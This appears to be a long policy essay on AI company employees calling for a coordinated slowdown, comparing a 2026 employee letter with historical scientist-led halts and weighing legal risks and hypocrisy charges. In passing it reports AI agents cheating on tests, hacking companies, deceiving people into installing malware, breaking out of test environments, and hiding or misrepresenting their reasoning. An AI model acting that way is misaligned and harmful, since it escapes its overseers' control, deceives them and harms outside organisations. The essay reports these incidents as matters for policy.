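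Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an early estimate, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, of the share of staff who signed. It was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably too high, since the signatories listed under Google include people from other parts of the company. Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. Most employees did not sign, though many may never have considered it. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than the rest.

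Mowshowitz attributes the long list of signatories to the wording. The text asked only for preparation, so people could sign it without believing it was already time to slow down. "Pace" also put off fewer people than "pause" or "shutdown" would have. The text does not spell out the worst dangers, so signatories did not have to endorse a particular view of them. Soares would have preferred a request for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence on its merits but thought the word "stop" would have driven many people away.

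The letter therefore leaves out most of what a legislator would need to know. It contains no estimate of the risk, no criteria for when to slow down, no description of the tools, and no commitment from the companies. This allowed people with quite different views to sign it. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at the same company, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development".

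Journalists did not always distinguish between preparing for a slowdown and calling for one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes tools for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary". But ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI down. Cautious wording helped to collect signatures, but it did not prevent headlines about a bolder demand.

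The letter has two weaknesses as a test of the 2025 dispute. Nanda's figure of 50 was about people willing to ask for everyone to be shut down, and the letter contains no such request. His worry about losing influence also hardly applied, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter publicly, so employees who signed it were agreeing with their employers. The letter shows that many insiders will speak when it is safe, but that is not what Soares was asking of them.

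### What followed the letter?

The US government was already paying attention before July. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. In the same month, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Axios reports that the day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

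The clearest political response came from Gottheimer, who backed the letter on 4 August. He mentioned the warnings of the people who build AI, then pointed to the recent attacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models on outside organisations and said they showed the need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The employees had not asked for mandatory rules. He seems to have wanted them because of the attacks and used the letter as support.

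On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws also cited recent incidents as the reason for urgency. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) mentions agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and calls this "a warning shot to us all".

Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. The letter may have made it easier for his rivals to agree with him so quickly, since senior people at their companies had already signed something similar. But it can hardly have changed Amodei's mind, because he had signed it and his company had been asking for a global pausing mechanism since June. The letter also gave the plaintiffs in the antitrust suit something to cite.

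On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use.
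- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It also requires the companies to ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, language that Mascellino connects to incidents Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. None of the four layers limits the pace of development. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who earlier in the month had publicly disagreed with slowing down, was able to sign.

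So the letter deserves little credit for the accord. The incidents better explain the accord's contents, and the accord doesn't provide the international effort the employees had requested. Parekh summarized the reaction to Amodei's essay in September as "Washington and Beijing pass". In his second essay, in late November, Amodei was still setting out what AI legislation should contain (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

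The letter probably did more to inform people than to change policy. After July, nobody could plausibly claim that only outsiders feared automated AI research. Kokotajlo raised his estimates of the chance of a careful approach to AI, largely because of the letter, though he stressed that they were guesses. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that such letters are very useful because officials know they can't judge the issue themselves and need political cover to act. Another reader thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, and that this one was aimed at a government that didn't want to share control of AI. Both could be right if the letter mainly helps politicians who already want to act.

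### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Even if politicians reject a halt, a public demand for one might make mandatory testing look reasonable by comparison. It might also make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. Sociologists call these radical flank effects and have tested for them in other movements.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 people in all. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement, which was sometimes radical. People supported the moderate group more when the other group was radical, because the moderates then seemed less extreme. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, had this effect, but radical aims did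 not.

A field study in Britain found a similar but small effect. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events may explain part of the rise.

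An employee who calmly says she would like a worldwide halt has a radical aim but uses ordinary tactics. On this evidence, her statement probably wouldn't make mandatory testing more popular by making it look moderate in comparison. The experiments don't prove that it would cause a backlash either. However, both studies measured the opinions of ordinary people, while much of the argument about AI concerns a few hundred legislators and officials.

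In three experiments reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the common complaint that talking about extinction distracts people from present harms. It does not show that the warnings made anyone support a halt.

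Research on climate change suggests that this last step is the difficult one. In *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. These participants' estimates of the agreement became more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 68th percentile. Their own belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action.

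Employees who speak out can expect something similar. They can fairly easily correct a mistaken idea of what insiders think, but they will probably not change many people's minds about policy. A warning about AI might have more effect than one about climate change, which most people had already heard a good deal about. But AI company employees don't have the near-consensus that climate scientists do.

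### What does speaking out cost?

Few people in the 2025 discussion expected a company to fire someone for a single remark. Nanda thought this would be unwise because it would create a martyr. He expected instead that a researcher who said controversial things in an interview would stop getting permission to give interviews. Press departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. He thought a company might fire someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say things that embarrassed it, but he wasn't sure even of that. He was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them.

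Soares thought that a company that withdrew permission over a passing remark would be safetywashing, because it would be using its researchers' work to reassure the public while preventing them from saying what they feared. Nanda answered that press officers are paid to avoid bad publicity, so their caution is weak evidence of how engineers or executives would treat a safety finding. Soares allowed that the first warning might come from bureaucratic habit, and suggested that the researcher then press the company for a considered decision. That is good advice, because a researcher who never asks may be obeying a rule that doesn't exist. The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in hindsight he could often find nothing definite behind it. An Anthropic employee who called for a long moratorium in the same discussion said that expressing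 such views inside the company had not caused them much trouble, but did not expect the same to be true elsewhere.

Some of the pressure to stay silent has been contractual. Kelsey Piper revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT Can Talk, But OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (2024) that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the article appeared. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns with regulators and, if other channels failed, with the public. Nanda was the only current employee who signed under his own name.

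Even without such a contract, employees have a lot to lose. They usually forfeit unvested shares if they leave, and a halt could reduce the value of the shares they keep. This makes an employee's call for a halt more believable, since few people argue against their own financial interests without meaning it. A foreign worker on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

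The *Right to Warn* signatories complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal. California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. The protections don't cover most engineers, or disclosures to journalists.

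SB 53 does not protect an employee who merely thinks that all companies should stop. Older California laws may help her. They forbid private employers to control their employees' political activities, and the state's Supreme Court decided in 1979 that this includes supporting a cause. An employee who campaigns for a halt in her own time probably has some protection. It is much less clear that the law would stop a company from cancelling her interviews or passing her over for an important project.

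| What a California employee does | Likely legal protection | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a specific catastrophic danger to the attorney general | SB 53, if managing such risks is her job | Managers quietly stop trusting her |
| Gives a journalist internal evidence of the danger | Little | Dismissal or a suit for breach of confidence |
| Says in her own time that she would prefer a joint halt | Laws on employees' political activity | Loss of influence |
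| Says the same in an interview the company arranged | Unclear | No more interviews |
| Signs a letter that the company supports | Hardly needed | Very little |

Researchers can therefore state a policy preference more safely than many seem to think, as long as they disclose no secrets and make clear that they speak for themselves. The risks are greater for people on temporary visas and for those whose work depends on the goodwill of senior managers. Some of the anonymous signers of the July letter presumably had reasons like these.

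### What do employees say anonymously?

In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

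The companies' own leaders had already said similar things in public, so a reader of their statements would have known that senior people thought AI was moving too fast. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman had promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

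The private views went further. Some of the insiders wanted training to stop, while their leaders talked about limits and pacing. Employees also criticised their executives, who they feared would put profits before safety, and several said the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

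Mills doesn't report how many of her sources wanted training to stop. Alarmed employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, so her account can't show what most employees think. But it does support Soares on one point, because it means at least some insiders hold a stronger view than the one in the July letter, and it is hard to find many who say so under their own names.

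Anonymity also limits what officials can do with this information. A senator who reads that some insiders want to stop training can't ask them why, or find out whether they run the safety tests or work in sales. He also can't tell whether they want their own company to stop alone or everyone to stop together. An employee could answer that last question in public without revealing anything about an unreleased model. Her evidence that the model is dangerous is probably confidential, but if managing such dangers is part of her job, SB 53 lets her take it to the attorney general.

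## What happened when earlier scientists asked for a halt to their own work?

Scientists have asked for limits on their own work several times. They got a halt in genetics in 1974 and in bird flu research in 2012. In both cases the people asking were among the few who could do the work, so they could begin by stopping it themselves. Physicists who objected to the atomic bomb and to missile defence lacked that control, because the government paying for the weapon could find other physicists.

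### One left the atomic bomb project and one stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that he lost this reason towards the end of 1944, when it became evident that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already shocked him by remarking at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat asked to leave the Los Alamos laboratory and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, he was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

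Rotblat's departure could hardly have persuaded his colleagues, because he was not allowed to explain it. Security officers had compiled a dossier that made him out to be a Soviet spy. Their chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat keep his reasons to himself. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025), a biography, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the account Rotblat wrote 40 years later, though "no less noble". James Chadwick, who led the British team, thought Rotblat's return would greatly benefit British nuclear physics, and Rotblat did not move fully into medical physics until 1950. His influence came from decades of campaigning. He was a leading figure in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed arms control,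 and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences.

Rotblat also described why others stayed after the German threat had gone. The most common reason was that they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and they put off debating its use until after the test. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

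Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, objected while staying on as chief physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory. His draft of 3 July 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and gathered 59 signatures. He softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that the bomb might be used if Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and still refused them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard, only 11 more than had signed the draft despite the large concession. Neither version asked anyone to stop building bombs.

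Truman never saw Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the military stopped it from circulating at the Oak Ridge site, on the grounds that it revealed that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, laboratory director J. Robert Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Groves made Szilard send the petition through official channels and then held it until August, when an assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret. Few signatories worked on weapons after the war, since some could not get a security clearance and others no longer wanted to do the work.

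Szilard had more success with a smaller request. In 1939 he and a handful of other physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Time's *Doomsday* treats this episode as the nearest precedent for what geneticists did in the 1970s. A French group published its results anyway, but a later arrangement worked better because journals held back sensitive papers while recording who had made each discovery, so scientists could keep quiet without losing credit. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) suggests something similar for AI research.

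### Gene splicing, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours with genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague worried that such a combination might get into living bacteria and infect laboratory staff. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he put off further experiments.

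In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Both would wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, and admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". Boyer and another signatory, Stanley Cohen, had developed the cloning technique that caused much of the alarm.

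About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that riskier experiments required stricter laboratories, with airlocks and showers at the top level. Many also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Within months, scientists had a safeguard they could build and test, which made it much easier to agree on how to resume.

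Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium. He is not a neutral witness, and a small laboratory could probably have broken it unnoticed. But the library's history is consistent with his account, and the NIH funded the great majority of this research, so a scientist caught cheating had a lot to lose. Berg thinks the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm themselves, against their own interests, and had let reporters attend the meeting. They also acted before an organised opposition had formed.

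Berg doubted that the same approach would work on disputes shaped by money or by deep moral disagreement. In 2008 he warned more strongly that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" (quoted by Portside, a news site). That may be too pessimistic, since Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that companies with no NIH money have followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. But those guidelines let companies continue most of their work, which a halt would not.

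The dangers people feared never appeared. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that regulators had by then relaxed the rules so far that most such experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them. Some scientists had said from the start that there was no risk, and they turned out to be right, but nobody had the data to prove it in 1974. The general halt lasted seven months. That was a short delay for the sake of checking, and it shows that a halt can be worthwhile even if the alarm turns out to be false, provided that someone is willing to end it.

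### Bird flu, 2012

The flu researchers stopped under more pressure. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread readily among ferrets. The US government, worried that terrorists might use the results, had asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers, including both men, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals. Fouchier admitted that the researchers were worried the government might stop their work, and called it "a pity that it has come to this", according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). US agencies that funded the work agreed to observe the pause.

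Michael Osterholm, a member of the board that advised the government on the papers, predicted that 60 days would be too short to produce an international plan. The pause lasted just over a year, during which the advisory board changed its mind and the journals then published both disputed papers in full. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 with a letter saying that some countries had reviewed their safety rules and others were close to doing so. The United States, which paid for much of the research, had not finished its review. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that Kawaoka would have to wait for the American rules, while Fouchier would within weeks restart the part of his work that the NIH did not fund.

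Scientists kept to this halt, but those with the most to gain from resuming the work decided when it would end. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also called the lack of an independent analysis regrettable, but credited the pause with bringing more scrutiny to the claimed benefits.

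Governments then took control. The United States suspended funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, an executive order in May 2025 called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes germs more harmful. The full policy followed on 28 July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), described it as the first explicit prohibition. The policy forbids federal support for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have one of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist a vaccine. Cobb (2026) adds in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science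 Research* that one independent board will review doubtful projects for every agency, which is close to what Ebright had said was missing 13 years earlier.

### Refusing money for missile defence

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, was meant to protect the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. In June 1985, Cornell physicists David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that the programme and its political acceptance depended "crucially" on scientists taking part, as Physics Today reported that summer. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at the University of Illinois.

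By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments. The programme's chief scientist said it would have no impact because most of the signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had a motive to play down the pledge, but figures in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* support him. In the first months of 1986, the programme's university office received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals and could fund only a tenth of them. If nine out of ten applicants had withdrawn, it could still have spent its whole budget, though it would have had to fund every proposal left. Engineers were also keener than physicists. At Cornell, by one estimate in Physics Today, up to a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts.

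Some opponents of SDI at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research on campus but dropped the idea. A university official thought they had realised that making research depend on political and moral approval would set a dangerous precedent. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the worry about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research.

The pledge was also meant to deny SDI the prestige of leading universities. Kogut, an organiser of the pledge, claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress, but organisers are inclined to believe that their campaigns work. The government ended SDI in 1993 without having built the shield. The end of the Cold War and the technical problems probably contributed far more to that than the pledge did. The physicists could also tell Congress that the system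 would not work, which is a good reason to stop paying for something. People who fear superintelligence lack that argument, because they are warning about a technology that might work extremely well.

### Mirror life, 2024

Many molecules in living things could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They asked that nobody try to create one, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped that work.

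The scientists who asked for a halt thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Scientists spent much of 2025 discussing what the restriction should cover, because mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine and can't reproduce on their own. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. It is too early to call this a success, since scientists have mostly been giving up something they couldn't do yet.

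### How does frontier AI compare?

| Case | Who had to agree | Money at stake | Rivalry between states | Would a violation show? | Stated end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | The US government | Very large | World war | No, the project was secret | None; the petition concerned use |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | A small field with one main funder | Little yet | Little | Sometimes, through publications | Better safety knowledge, with a meeting planned |
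| Bird flu, 2012 | A few dozen researchers | Research grants | Little | Probably, since few laboratories did the work | 60 days, later extended |
| Missile defence, 1985 | Thousands of possible contractors | Large | Cold War | Often, through contracts | None |
| Mirror life, 2024 | A few laboratories and their funders | Little yet | Little so far | Probably, over years of work | Evidence of safety |
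| Frontier AI | A few companies and at least two governments | Very large | Strong | Large training runs, yes; new methods, often not | Varies by proposal |

Frontier AI has few developers, as bird flu research did, and that is the most encouraging part of the comparison. But Fouchier and Kawaoka did not have investors expecting a return, and no other country was racing to make bird flu more contagious. AI is much closer in money and rivalry to the atomic bomb and missile defence, where the scientists' objections had little visible effect. Whether governments could overcome that rivalry depends on whether they can meet the conditions for a joint halt, which none of the successful scientific pauses had to meet.

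In both biological halts, the NIH paid for much of the research and could enforce a rule by withholding grants, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. No public agency could halt frontier AI development this way, because private investors and customers pay for the largest training runs. Those runs would continue even if a US president ended federal support for AI research.

AI developers also have nothing like the weakened bacteria that made it easier for the geneticists to resume. They have test environments, but OpenAI's agents broke out of one in July 2026, and researchers disagree about whether reliable control would take one year of work or many. An AI halt that waited for a similar safeguard might last much longer than seven months, giving more people time to turn against it.

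A ban on superintelligence alone looks more like the request about mirror life, since it concerns something nobody has built. But a biologist can give up mirror bacteria and still do most of what she did before, whereas AI companies earn money from each step towards more capable systems, and nobody agrees on which step would be the last safe one.

Berg, Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adamala each stopped the work they were asking others to stop, and continued the rest of their research. Most AI employees who have called for a slowdown are still doing the work they want slowed, so they seem more like Szilard. Being inside the project gave him access to the people who mattered, but he still could not get a letter to the president. AI employees have more freedom than he did because they can publish their letters.

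### Famous halts and forgotten ones

Five well-known cases can't show how often such requests succeed. People remember Asilomar because it worked, and Szilard's petition because the bomb destroyed two cities. Other scientists have presumably asked their colleagues to stop something, received no answer and gone back to work. Historians have little reason to write about those requests, so the famous cases probably make success look more common than it is.

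There is also a bias in the other direction, because a technology that nobody develops leaves few traces and people rarely count it as an example of restraint. Grace lists valuable technologies that she thinks safety or ethical concerns have slowed drastically, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. Without a treaty between them, countries have mostly avoided genetically altering babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it. Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace's list includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators kept these vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

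Her list is good evidence that some profitable technologies can be stopped. It is much weaker evidence on whether scientists can stop one by asking. Most of the restraint in her examples came from regulators, public disgust and high costs, and recombinant DNA is the only case she credits to researchers who organised a moratorium on their own experiments. A better test would follow up every public call for a halt that scientists made in some period, including the ones nobody answered.

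## Is it hypocritical to call for a halt and keep building?

Berg put off his own experiments before he asked other geneticists to defer theirs. Few people who ask for a slowdown from inside an AI company have done anything similar, and critics quickly notice. When Anthropic published a post in June 2026 asking for a way to slow or pause frontier AI worldwide, it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026). In the same post, Anthropic said its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Futurism called the timing "convenient", because an industry-wide stop would have cemented Anthropic's lead.

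### What the accusation can mean

People who call someone a hypocrite may mean that she is insincere. The analyst Rob Enderle made this charge against Anthropic in SiliconANGLE (2026), arguing that the company was hyping its abilities to investors. Another analyst, Holger Mueller, wondered whether Anthropic wanted a freeze to catch up or to keep its lead. A freeze can look selfish in either case, so Anthropic's possible gain from one is weak evidence about what its leaders believe.

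They may instead mean that she breaks a rule she applies to others, like a minister who orders everyone to stay at home and then goes to a party. She does break her own rule by continuing to build if she thinks every company should stop immediately, whatever the others do, but not if she thinks the leading companies should all stop together, because no joint stop has begun.

Or they may mean that she has lost the standing to blame anyone. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace explains this idea in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). In his view, blaming people means making a moral demand of them, which commits the blamer to examining her own conduct too. A hypocrite skips that examination and exposes others to disapproval while protecting herself from it, as though her interest in avoiding blame counted for more than theirs. Her criticism may be true, but the people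 she criticises can reply that she is in no position to make it.

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, added in *Casting the First Stone* (2006) that people can also lose this standing by helping to cause what they condemn. That objection would apply to a company that complained about a race it was helping to drive. It hardly applies to a researcher who says she wishes everyone would stop, since she isn't blaming anybody. It would apply more to her if she called engineers at rival companies reckless while doing much the same work herself.

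None of the three charges affects whether a halt is good policy, just as a doctor who smokes is still right that smoking causes cancer. Insincerity matters a little, because an expert's warning is weaker evidence if she doesn't believe it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of why people bring it up, and people's motives don't change whether the arguments about overhang and verification are sound.

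Audiences judge a proposal partly by the conduct of the person making it. *Climate Change Communicators' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Audience's Policy Support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) found that people considered a climate advocate with a large carbon footprint less credible and were less willing to support the policies she recommended. Much of this effect disappeared if she had since cut her own emissions. An AI researcher who calls for a halt should probably expect the same reaction, even if it is illogical.

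### Favouring a rule without following it alone

The usual defence is that someone can want a rule that binds everyone without being willing to follow it alone. A rich woman can vote for higher taxes on the rich without sending the government extra money. A government can want to abolish nuclear weapons and keep its own until other countries give up theirs. Neither is asking for an exemption, because both would obey the rule if it applied to everyone.

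In a 1975 review of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel argued that a state may force people to support the poor through taxes even though it would be unreasonable to insist that they give the same amount voluntarily. A tax spares people from repeatedly deciding to give up money that their neighbours are keeping.

Cohen was less forgiving. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he asked why rich people who believe in equality hold on to their money in an unequal society. One excuse is that a single person's gift is too small to matter. But a gift can transform the lives of the people who receive it, even if it leaves national inequality unchanged. Another excuse is that if a rich person gives alone, she and her children fall behind their equally rich friends, whereas a tax would affect them all. That real burden limits how much she is obliged to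 give, but it doesn't show that giving would be pointless.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about personal emissions. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that it isn't wrong to drive a petrol-guzzling car for fun, because one drive makes no difference to the climate. He thought people's main duty was to get governments to act. In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), John Nolt estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions seriously harm or kill one or two people. His estimate is rough, but if it is anywhere near right, individuals can't excuse their emissions by saying they make no difference.

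The defence works best where acting alone would achieve nothing or do harm. A country that disarms alone may leave its enemies stronger. But a gift to the poor does some good whatever other people do, which is why Cohen's question is uncomfortable. Frontier AI could be like either case. As in the earlier example of the careful and the reckless developer, whether stopping alone helps depends on how the rival responds and how much the careful developer was speeding up the race.

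Two differences make the defence harder to use for AI than for taxes. First, the rich egalitarian fails to help, while someone who does capabilities work adds to the danger she warns about, and most people think that needs more justification. Most people wouldn't accept "I'll stop when everyone else does" from a man who commits assaults. Second, a leading AI company's contribution is far from negligible. An individual engineer among thousands can more plausibly say that her own work changes little, though the same is true of one driver among millions.

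### Telling a condition from an excuse

It is easy to say "I would stop if everyone else did" when nobody expects everyone else to stop, and the promise can become an excuse to continue. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits its members, who now include all five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, brought cases against the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, accusing them of failing to do so. The court dismissed the cases in 2016 on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on whether the states had negotiated in good faith.

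Four tests can help to distinguish a sincere conditional position from an excuse:

1. The speaker states the condition publicly. Rivals can't respond to an offer they haven't heard, and nobody can hold her to it later.
2. The condition could be met, and other people could check whether it had been. A promise to stop once every government on Earth agrees is close to a promise never to stop.
3. She works to bring the condition about. If she really wants a joint halt, she has a reason to make one more likely.
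4. She bears some cost in the meantime, because people who don't mean what they say are less willing to pay for it.

The last test provides evidence of sincerity, not proof. Suppose that half the people who say they would stop if others did are sincere, and that 60% of the sincere ones would give up something valuable to show it, against 10% of the rest. Someone who makes the sacrifice is 86% likely to be sincere, but someone who doesn't is still 31% likely to be. Many sincere people have families to support or see no use in the gesture.

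Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave up his shares, which according to Fortune (2026) protects him from the charge of making millions from Anthropic's public offering while telling others not to. The same article criticized his warning for giving little detail. Giving up the shares made his worry more believable, but it didn't show whether he was right.

### An employee who preferred a moratorium

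The Anthropic employee who in 2025 called a decades-long global moratorium a substantial improvement on the status quo also explained why they were still doing capabilities work. They thought their work was probably good on balance because it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though they counted its effect on the speed of AI progress as a downside. The employee said they would probably have quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of the people at other companies had felt the same way.

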